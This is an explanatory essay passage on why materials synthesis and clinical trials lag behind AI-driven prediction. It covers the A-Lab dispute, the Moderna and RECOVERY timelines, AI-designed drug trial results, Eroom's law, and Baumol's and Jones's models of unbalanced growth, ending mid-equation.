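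Heat also changes which arrangement of atoms is most stable. The databases contain ordered crystals, with each element in its own position, but in a hot furnace two similar elements often share positions at random. About half of the ICSD's entries have some disorder of this kind (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). A disordered crystal may have the same formula as the predicted one but be a different material, often one that is already known.

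The University of Florida group tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. It used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the ingredients together in under a minute. Only eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered form of the compound. Three of those eight were completely new (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si), and the group later found another three in older papers after a more thorough search. Ten of the other targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted one, eleven separated into other substances, and the rest formed another mixed crystal or gave patterns that the group could not identify. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

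Some of the failed targets might form by a route other than arc melting. The group also found that the failures were partly predictable. Eleven targets passed three checks that require no laboratory work: they were unlikely to be disordered according to a model, they were below the hull in one database, and a simulation showed no vibration that would pull the structure apart. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The group devised these checks after seeing the results, so they need to be tested on new targets, but earlier work also suggests that the choice of targets matters a great deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted in a well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none.

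### The A-Lab and the dispute about its results

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, is the best-known attempt to close the gap between prediction and synthesis. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe its three stations, linked by robot arms, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The first weighs and mixes the starting powders, the second heats them in four furnaces that hold up to eight samples each, and the third grinds the product and scans it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software trained on 33,343 recipes from published papers proposes the ingredients and a temperature. If less than half of the product is the target compound, another program identifies which intermediate compounds hindered the reaction and suggests a different route.

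For one calcium iron phosphate, the original ingredients formed two intermediates that would release almost no energy by combining, so the reaction stalled. The program chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which could release about ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%. Cases like this explain why recipes often fail even for stable compounds. Only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their target, and a target's predicted stability did not clearly indicate whether the lab could make it.

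The first version of the paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. A group led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London re-examined these products and two more that the Berkeley team had made with human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and the X-ray patterns of some others fitted mixtures of known compounds better. They put much of the blame on the automated analysis, in which software adjusts a model crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. They considered such software not yet reliable, and thought the Berkeley team had looked for evidence of the new compound without properly ruling out known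 ones.

*Nature* had corrected the paper by January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The count is now 36 of 57 targets, with four results inconclusive and one compound removed because it was in the software's training data.

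In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty but not the whole argument about whether the robots made the intended materials. They count a target as made if a partly disordered version forms with the same composition and basic structure, whereas Leeman and colleagues would often call that version a different material. Both definitions are reasonable, but the stricter one is the right test of a claim to have discovered something. The work is still useful, because robots made dozens of specified powders, or close relatives of them, without a chemist choosing each step. But 30 of the 36 came from recipes modelled on the literature, and those recipes worked more often for targets that resembled known materials. The literature therefore offers this method the least guidance on the GNoME proposals that are least like known materials.

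### Robotic laboratories in 2026

Robotic laboratories now handle several kinds of chemistry. They are called self-driving laboratories when software also picks the next experiment. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot, built at the University of Liverpool, that carries samples between a reactor and a chromatography instrument and cleans the reactor between runs. Its yields and purity match a human chemist's. Based on timings rather than measured output, the team estimates that a robot running several reactors around the clock could complete 12 times as many reactions a week as a person.

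Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. In the 2023 run the lab tested about 21 recipes a day, so a person at a hundredth of that speed would test one about every five days. That seems slow for a trained chemist with a furnace, so the claim may be overstated unless the lab has become much faster since or the comparison includes the analysis.

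People still look after these laboratories, although they no longer have to be there all the time. In the A-Lab they load the powders and containers, clean the sample holders and decide what to investigate. Szymanski and colleagues put the hardware fault rate at about 3.9% across the stations over a year and a half. When a rack jams at night, Sisson writes, the system alerts a graduate student, who can look through the cameras from bed and try to fix it. In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) describes an AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot, which also still needs an expert involved.

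The A-Lab's cost is harder to establish because the 2023 paper describes its equipment, including a custom-built powder station, three robot arms, four furnaces and an X-ray instrument, but gives no prices. The cost per confirmed compound would be a useful figure, and it depends as much on checking the compounds as on the robots. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 automated workflows in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* and make a similar complaint about output figures, that a laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence.

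### The steps that remain slow

Robots speed up handling, but they do not make powders react faster. The A-Lab warms its samples at 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C, which takes more than two hours, and later holds them at full temperature for four hours. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make. The usual remedy is to regrind the powder and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, and the team obtained two more compounds by doing this by hand. A laboratory can heat many samples at once by adding furnaces, so slow reactions limit how quickly it can improve one recipe more than how many recipes it can try.

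Characterisation (working out what a sample is) can take much longer than making the sample. The A-Lab made its samples in 17 days, and the correction came about two years after the paper. Sometimes an ordinary X-ray pattern is not enough to identify a sample. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, so for two of the Florida targets, any signal that the two elements occupy separate positions would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line. A chemist then needs another technique, often on a better sample.

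Better samples are hard to get. The A-Lab counts a compound as made when it is the main component of a sample, and many of its samples contain a good deal of other material. Chemists can often purify a liquid by distilling it or passing it through a column, but Leeman and colleagues point out that the components of a solid mixture may be almost impossible to separate. Impurities can distort measurements of how well a material conducts or catalyses. The Florida group reached 91% to 97% purity in its three new compounds by heating them at 1,000 °C for a week.

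Predictions help little with scale-up, which comes later. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, enough for testing in a device, but a factory needs tonnes of consistent quality made from affordable ingredients. For cuprate magnets, the equivalent problem was making the tape.

### Has prediction outrun synthesis?

Before GNoME, Gregoire (2019), in *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery*, called synthesis a primary bottleneck because computers were predicting energy materials so quickly. A recent review, *From prediction to realization*, compares millions of predicted stable structures with the several hundred that laboratories had made by the time of publication. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the smaller number excludes any made later.

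The growth of the ICSD gives a better idea of the pace of synthesis. Nguyen and colleagues' copy, which ends in 2015, has 167,500 entries, and Leeman and colleagues put the total at about 200,000 in early 2024. This record of crystals that people have made therefore grew by about 4,000 entries a year, or 2%. GNoME raised the number of predicted stable crystals from 48,000 to more than 400,000 in one project. At 4,000 a year, laboratories would need 95 years to make the 380,000 new ones.

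Most of them are probably not worth attempting, however. If only 3 in 34 turned out to be makeable and new, as in the Florida test, the list would contain about 34,000 real discoveries, or some eight years of work at the present pace. This estimate is rough because the Florida targets came from other databases. Many ICSD entries also repeat known compounds, so the true pace of discovery is slower and the backlog longer. Either way, prediction is ahead of synthesis, but by much less than the headline numbers suggest. Better filters could shorten the backlog without new furnaces. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) ranked predictions by how likely a laboratory was to succeed in making them, and made 7 of 16 targets in three days. Six of the seven were already in the literature, according to a count cited by Di Gianluca and colleagues.

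Materials in use are harder to count, since there seems to be no register of them comparable to the ICSD. The known cases suggest that their number grows slowly and for other reasons. Sony put lithium cobalt oxide into commercial batteries in 1991, 11 years after chemists identified it as a cathode material. Nguyen and colleagues found no jump in new structures during the boom in two-dimensional materials after 2010, because researchers were mostly finding new properties in layered crystals already in the ICSD. More predictions or faster synthesis would have done little to speed up that work.

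## How medicine depends on the infrastructure of clinical trials

New drugs, like predicted crystals, have to be tested, but the tests take place in people. A laboratory can test more predicted crystals by buying another furnace to heat powders, but a company that wants to test more drugs must find patients with the right disease, hospitals willing to treat and monitor them, and a regulator that allows the trial.

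### What a trial system consists of

Trials take place at sites, usually hospitals or clinics. The sponsor, normally the company that owns the drug, signs a contract with each site, trains its staff and obtains approval from an ethics committee. Doctors at the site then look for eligible patients, though the eligibility rules can exclude most patients. For example, a trial may accept only people at one stage of a disease who have never taken a rival drug. Research nurses explain the trial to patients, ask for their consent, draw blood and record side effects.

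Regulators require sponsors to make doses for people under "good manufacturing practice", rules that call for documented procedures and tests of every batch, so a compound made on a chemist's bench is not yet fit for a trial. Data systems collect the results from every site, and an independent committee examines them during the trial and can stop it if the drug harms people or plainly works. The regulator reviews the plan before the first dose and the evidence at the end.

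Sponsors usually test a drug in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and gradually raise the dose to learn which doses are safe and how the body absorbs and removes the drug. In phase 2 they give it to perhaps one hundred to several hundred patients to see whether it has any effect on the disease, and at what dose. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A computer assigns these patients to groups at random so doctors cannot steer the healthier ones towards the new drug.

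### Delays that come from organisation

Part of any trial is spent waiting for the disease to progress. If a drug is meant to slow the loss of lung function over a year, patients have to take it for a year. Shaywitz (2026) remarks in *AI in Drug R&D* that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster. The rest of the trial is spent on organisation: negotiating with hospitals one by one, waiting for ethics committees, opening sites that then recruit no patients, and planning the next phase only after the last one ends.

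Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and began a phase 3 trial of it in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each, and the company expects it to last until the end of 2029. That is more than three years for a one-year treatment, and finding patients probably accounts for most of the difference. If enrolment takes two years, an average site will find one patient every three and a half months.

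The speed of clinical trials also differs between countries in ways that biology can't explain. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*, a summary of FDA figures, describes an Australian scheme under which sponsors can give the first dose within five to six weeks, with no regulator reviewing the data beforehand. China offers some innovative drugs a review in 30 working days, and its sites can enrol patients two to three times faster than American ones, partly because more of their patients have not yet had other treatment. In the United States, a first trial in humans may take up to two years to complete, according to the FDA (2026). The agency published these comparisons while promoting a reform, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. Ethics approval alone can take months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius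 and colleagues, 2025) cites average waits of between 50 and 138 days.

### The Moderna vaccine in 2020

Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine to be developed was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed their COVID-19 vaccine in less than a year. Its active ingredient is messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the surface of the virus. Once researchers have a virus's genetic sequence, they can write the sequence of such a vaccine on a computer.

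| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus | – |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle the sequence of the vaccine | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for use in people | 25 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives an injection (phase 1) | 38 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 133 |
| 30 November | Moderna announces the main result and applies for authorisation | 126 |
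| 18 December | FDA authorises the vaccine for emergency use | 18 |

The United States authorized Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 342 days after the virus's genome was published. Designing the vaccine took 2 of those days. The clinical trials took 259 days from the first injection to the application for authorization, about three quarters of the total. If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days.

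Those two days followed years of preparation, though. Structural biologists had already studied the spikes of related coronaviruses and found two small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. The designers put the same changes into the new vaccine. They could not have used the new virus's own spike structure, because electron microscopists did not publish it until February.

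Moderna and the government saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another. Moderna started phase 2 at the end of May, before publishing the phase 1 results, and phase 3 while still following the phase 2 volunteers. The government paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. It also brought in research networks that had run HIV vaccine trials. The 99 phase 3 sites enrolled about 30,000 people in 87 days, even though Moderna slowed enrolment in September to recruit more volunteers from minority groups.

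Biology limited how fast the remaining steps could go. Volunteers had two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted cases only from 14 days after the second, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result until six weeks after the first dose. The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. By the main analysis there were 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group, which gives an efficacy of 94.1%. The wait was short because the virus was spreading quickly in the United States that autumn. Chinese vaccine makers had to run their large trials abroad because China had too few cases left.

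### RECOVERY

Most of the infrastructure for Britain's RECOVERY trial existed before the pandemic. The University of Oxford ran the trial, which tested treatments on patients in hospital with COVID-19. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after they drafted the plan. Within about two months they had enrolled more than 10,000 patients, and 176 hospitals eventually contributed to the first results.

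The National Health Service treats nearly everyone in the UK, so the organisers of the RECOVERY trial could bring in hospitals across the country at once instead of negotiating with hundreds of separate owners. Research nurses on public salaries already worked in those hospitals, and national records of deaths and hospital stays let the researchers follow patients without extra visits. Horby and Landray also asked little of exhausted staff. A doctor or nurse filled in a short web form, a computer picked the treatment at random, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later.

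On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the first patient joined the RECOVERY trial, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, saved lives among patients hospitalized with Covid-19. Of the 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who had only usual care. The effect was largest among patients on ventilators (29.3% against 41.4%) and smaller among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator (23.3% against 26.2%). The drug did not help patients who needed no oxygen. More of them died with it than without it (17.8% against 14.0%), though that difference could be due to chance.

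RECOVERY had to be large to detect the 2.8-percentage-point difference in death rates that it found overall. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about four points. Doctors elsewhere ran many trials of that size or smaller. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA estimated in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Many countries had the patients, doctors and drugs, but most organisers spread them across too many small trials to learn much.

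RECOVERY is a favourable case. Doctors already knew the side effects of dexamethasone, 28-day mortality is quick to measure, and the pandemic filled the wards with eligible patients. A company with a new drug for Alzheimer's disease has none of these advantages. It could still benefit from standing contracts with hospitals, nurses already in post and automatic follow-up through patient records, which save time whatever the disease.

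### How AI-designed drugs have fared

AI has so far been used mostly before trials begin. The main evidence on how the resulting drugs perform in trials comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which covered drugs from more than 100 AI-focused companies. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, 75 of these drugs had entered trials since 2015, including existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded (87.5%), as did four of the ten that had completed phase 2 (40%).

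*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives success rates for ordinary drugs of 40% to 65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2, so the AI drugs did better in phase 1 and no better in phase 2. The phase 2 rate for AI drugs is very uncertain, because four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports an advantage for AI companies in phase 2, with 45% against 29% for the industry, but gives no sample size. Most of that gap comes from the lower industry figure, so it may reflect a different way of counting.

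The pattern has two plausible explanations. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing molecules with suitable properties but has not yet reduced the uncertainty about biology. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender and his co-authors give an explanation less favorable to AI, that most AI companies picked well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs the drug. Both explanations may be partly right.

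When more drugs pass phase 1, more phase 2 trials are needed. If the figures hold up, about 88 of every 100 candidates will go on to phase 2, compared with 40 to 65 before, and hospitals will have to find patients for all of them. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to replacing a Toyota with a Ferrari in the queue for a single toll booth.

Several AI-designed or AI-selected drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists a drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial. Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working (Fortune, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025). Exscientia dropped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect,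 according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Failures like these are normal in drug development and are notable only because the companies promised so much.

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that its developer, Insilico, got from target to candidate in 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*. This is encouraging, but the trial split its patients among three dosing schedules and a placebo, so each average comes from fewer than 20 people. Phase 3 will take about twice as long as finding the drug did.

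The strongest phase 3 results belong to zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda tested it on nearly 3,000 patients and reports that about 70% had clear or almost clear skin at week 16. In a separate comparison, more than 2.5 times as many patients achieved completely clear skin as with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same protein. RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026) gives the company's figures. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its designers used software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning. In Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, Schrödinger's chief executive says that nobody heard about the achievement because "we weren't calling it AI". Researchers already knew that the drug's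 target was a good one, so the results are evidence that computers can help improve a molecule, but little evidence that they can help find new causes of disease.

AI also contributed to a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck that has succeeded in phase 3. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) explains that the companies use AI to choose tumour targets for each patient. This helps doctors tailor a treatment, which is a different task from discovering a drug that works for everyone with a disease.

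In February 2026 Singh wrote that the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. In November zasocitinib, the closest to approval, was still awaiting a decision, which Takeda expects in the first quarter of 2027. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service in September that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate because too few have completed late-stage development. He would benefit from claiming the opposite, which makes his assessment somewhat more credible.

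### Eroom's law and the quality of laboratory models

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of some 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. The decline continued even as chemists learned to make far more molecules per person and biologists learned to sequence DNA far more cheaply. It stopped around 2010, and in 2020 Scannell and others reported that output per dollar had risen somewhat since then.

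The 2012 paper listed several causes, including more cautious regulators and competition from the good, cheap drugs already on the market. If existing treatment works well, a new drug can usually offer only a small improvement, which takes a larger trial to detect, as the dexamethasone figures illustrate.

In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley added a different explanation. Before a company tries a drug on people, it tests candidates in laboratory models of the disease, such as cell cultures and mice. Scannell and Bosley argued that the predictive validity of these models, meaning how well they predict a drug's performance in patients, matters much more than how many candidates are tested in them.

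Suppose, as a simplification, that drug candidates' true value to patients follows a bell curve, and that a laboratory model gives each candidate a score. The correlation between score and true value runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. If the correlation is 0.5 and a company picks the top scorer out of 1,000 candidates, that drug will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises the figure to 1.9, but so does keeping 1,000 candidates and using a model with a correlation of 0.6. Scannell and Bosley found that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

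They also suggested why models might get worse on average over time. Good models lead to good drugs, and once a disease has good drugs, companies stop working on it. Animal tests predicted quite well which antibiotics would cure people, so researchers found many antibiotics. Diseases with poor animal models, like Alzheimer's, are left over.

Shaywitz, who wrote a paper with Bender and Scannell, says they compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across drug development and found that better clinical success, especially around phase 2, made the most difference. AI developers have concentrated on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Public databases hold more than a million such molecules, but companies have brought only thousands of drugs to market. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, compares this to making keys for the wrong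 locks. By her count, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets.

Koller isn't neutral, because her company depends on the idea that better data about human biology will lead to better drugs. But she acknowledges in her own review that some drugs fail for other reasons, such as too little of the drug reaching the right tissue, or the sponsor designing or running the trial badly. A good drug can therefore fail because of a poor trial system, and better biology would not fix that.

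Even so, medicine depends on biology for more than new ideas. It needs biologists to supply disease models that weed out bad candidates before they use up patients and trial sites. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, hopes that AI could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12% within a decade, and thinks it could cut average development time from about 12 years to eight. At 8%, 25 candidates yield two medicines. At 12% they yield three, so the same trial system would produce half as many again without a single extra site. (Reuters puts the current approval rate at about 12%, in a report that appears as KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Such figures vary with which drugs and years people count.)

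### Estimates of how far AI could speed up biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much general-purpose AI, such as large language models, could speed up biomedical research as a whole. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large, so they built one scenario for each group. For current AI, they assume that all work that can be accelerated goes twice as fast. For highly capable future systems, they assume that cognitive tasks such as reading, planning and analysis go 100 times as fast and physical laboratory work 25 times as fast.

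They then applied both scenarios to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of biological processes that can't be sped up. Current AI would shorten the project to 19.5 months. Future AI would make it ten times as fast, shortening it to 3.6 months, three of them spent on the biological processes. If future AI sped up only the cognitive work, the project would still take just over a year.

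The large factors are probably too optimistic for whole projects. Some come from companies describing their own products, and many cover only a single step. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that robots often gain by handling many samples at once, which increases a laboratory's output without making any one experiment faster. Their hypothetical project also ends with a publication. A new drug would still need years of clinical trials, which would make the share of time that AI cannot shorten much larger.

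In a survey, eight senior biomedical researchers judged the estimates against projects they had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of that time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who rated experiment design thought the 100-fold figure was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought the 25-fold figure for running experiments was too high. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. The researchers found large gains more plausible in writing papers and obtaining ethics approval. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight people cannot represent a whole field, and experts may underestimate how much of their own work a machine could do, but these researchers' doubts about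 experiments match the experience with robotic laboratories.

### Reforms and AI tools in 2026

The US government has started several reforms that target organisational delay. In June 2026 the FDA announced measures under Operation TrialBlazer. One clarifies how much manufacturing data a company needs for a phase 1 trial, because some had been submitting more than necessary. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that this could save companies 6 to 12 months.

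In September the FDA opened a pilot that pairs companies with experienced research institutions. Reviewers will look at each part of an application for a first human trial as it arrives, and the pilot encourages hospitals to do their ethics review and site preparation at the same time. There are no results yet, as the agency will choose eight to ten pairs by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

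The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug, but its new default is one. Its leaders at the time predicted a "surge in drug development". BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026) casts doubt on this, because regulators in other countries and the insurers who pay for drugs may still want a second trial.

Faster review of finished applications is the one reform with measured effects. Under a voucher programme that began in 2025, the FDA approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after the companies applied, compared with a usual target of six to ten months. This saves months, but the trials that come before review take years. BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED* counted four approvals under the programme by the spring of 2026, all for new uses or versions of existing products. BioSpace's *Summit's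 rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight* reported that the programme was winding down by November.

AI tools have been slower to reach the expensive parts of clinical trials. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Shaywitz expects AI to improve site selection and the search for suitable patients. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he fears it will be limited to easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, while companies still open hundreds of sites and enrol patients much as before. No trial has yet shown which of them is right. A fair test would compare enrolment times at similar sites with and without the software.

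Other developers want to avoid trials that would fail. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen company, simulates drugs in virtual patients. In July it gave Reuters predictions for several trials whose results were not yet out, and five of the first six proved correct. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy would disappoint, but wrongly expected Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen to succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about one time in nine, so the record is promising but too short to rely on.

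According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, a Stanford team used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week and look for traits that successful drug targets shared. Drugs did better when their target gene was active mainly in one type of cell and tended to be either on or off rather than active at intermediate levels. Such drugs were 40% more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market. These are correlations in historical data, and companies may have had other reasons to be confident about those targets. The team now plans to test more of the system's proposed targets in the laboratory.

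## Why one slow input can hold back fast ones

Testing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far longer than designing it. Economists have studied this kind of imbalance since the 1960s, when William Baumol and William Bowen tried to explain why live theatre and music kept getting more expensive.

### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, splits the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work rises steadily in the progressive sector, which includes most manufacturing, but hardly changes in the nonprogressive sector. Baumol traces the difference to the role of labour. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching and live music, the hours are a large part of what people pay for. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians a total of two and a half hours of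 work, and audiences don't want them to play it faster.

Musicians and factory workers can change jobs, so in the long run their wages rise together. A factory that makes 3% more per hour each year can pay 3% higher wages without raising its prices, but an orchestra can't. The cost of a concert therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner, even if the orchestra is well managed.

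If buyers keep dividing their money between the two sectors as before, they get less and less of the slow sector's output relative to the fast sector's, and some activities nearly disappear. Baumol's examples include handmade pottery and large stately houses. If buyers instead insist on the same mix of goods, more and more workers have to move into the slow sector, and the whole economy's growth falls towards zero.

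Suppose that half the workforce starts in each sector, that productivity grows by 3% a year in the fast sector and not at all in the slow one, and that people always want the two outputs in the same proportion. By Baumol's formula, the economy at first grows by 1.5% a year. After 50 years, 82% of workers are in the slow sector and growth is about 0.5%. After 100 years, 95% are in the slow sector and growth is 0.14%. Total output never more than doubles, because even if the fast sector needed no workers, the slow sector would have only twice as many as it started with.

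This shift of spending towards the slowest-improving activities is the Baumol effect. *Must the growth rate decline?*, a Bank of England paper, notes that economists often apply the conclusion about slowing growth to rich countries, where resources have been moving into services. The American data that Baumol, Blackman and Wolff assembled in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (1985) fit the case of a constant mix of goods and services. The number of graduates or concerts attended had, if anything, fallen slightly relative to the number of watches and shoes made. Services employed a growing share of workers just to keep up with the output of goods.

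Clinical trials belong partly to each of Baumol's two sectors. When a trial measures lung capacity after 52 weeks, the year of waiting is part of the result, much as the half hour of playing is part of the quintet. The hours a nurse spends searching for eligible patients are more like the labour used to make an air conditioner, because the regulator doesn't care how many there were. Baumol's argument therefore applies much better to delays caused by the disease than to those caused by how the trial is organised.

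### Activities with a fast part and a slow part

Baumol, Blackman and Wolff extended the argument to the many activities that combine fast and slow work. They called these activities asymptotically stagnant, meaning that they come to behave more and more like the slow sector. Baumol (1985), in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, gives the example of computing, citing estimates that programming and other labour-intensive work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s to some 80% by the end of the decade, because hardware had become so cheap.

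Suppose a department spends $80 on hardware and $20 on programmers. If the price of that hardware falls to a sixteenth of what it was, the department spends $5 on it and still $20 on programmers, who now take 80% of the budget. The total falls from $100 to $25, but even free hardware would save only another $5. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, quoted in Asymptosis' *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities*, describe the fast-improving part as "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position". Real departments also bought more computers and hired more programmers, so the example shows only the mechanism.

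Baumol and Wolff (1983), in *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D*, applied the argument to research. Baumol returned to it in 1985, when he counted research among the information activities that depend on skilled labour. Research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Wages rise with productivity, so research becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and firms may buy less of it. If they do, productivity growth slows, and so does the rise in the relative cost of research. Governments and companies that value research enough may keep paying for it, however. Because each step takes time, Baumol thought that productivity growth and the relative cost of research might go through cycles.

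Baumol claimed in 1967 that whether an activity belongs to the slow or the fast sector depends on its technological structure and is not an accident of history. In 1985 he listed software production as a handicraft, along with teaching and certain types of research. Software production is now one of the activities that AI speeds up most, which counts against his claim. AI may therefore change which part of research is slow. For Baumol the slow part was people thinking, but in many laboratory sciences it may become the experiments.

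### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Jones works out how much faster research can become when machines improve at only some of it. He treats research as a large set of tasks and asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide its money among them. Three quantities determine the answer:

- g, the share of tasks that machines do. Microscopes and centrifuges count as machines, as well as AI.
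- C, the machines' cost advantage, or how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, averaged over the tasks that machines do.
- θ (theta), the strength of bottlenecks. It is below 0, and the further below, the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

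In Jones's equation 8, the rate of progress is the budget divided by the average cost of research work, multiplied by factors for the difficulty of the problem that cancel out in a comparison. Let m be the cost of a unit of work when a machine does it, and h the cost when a person does it. The average cost is

[g × m^r + (1 − g) × h^r]^(1/r), where r = θ/(θ − 1).

If people did everything, the average cost would simply be h. Dividing h by the average cost, and writing C for h/m, gives the speed-up over all-human research:

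speed-up = [g × C^(−r) + (1 − g)]^(−1/r).

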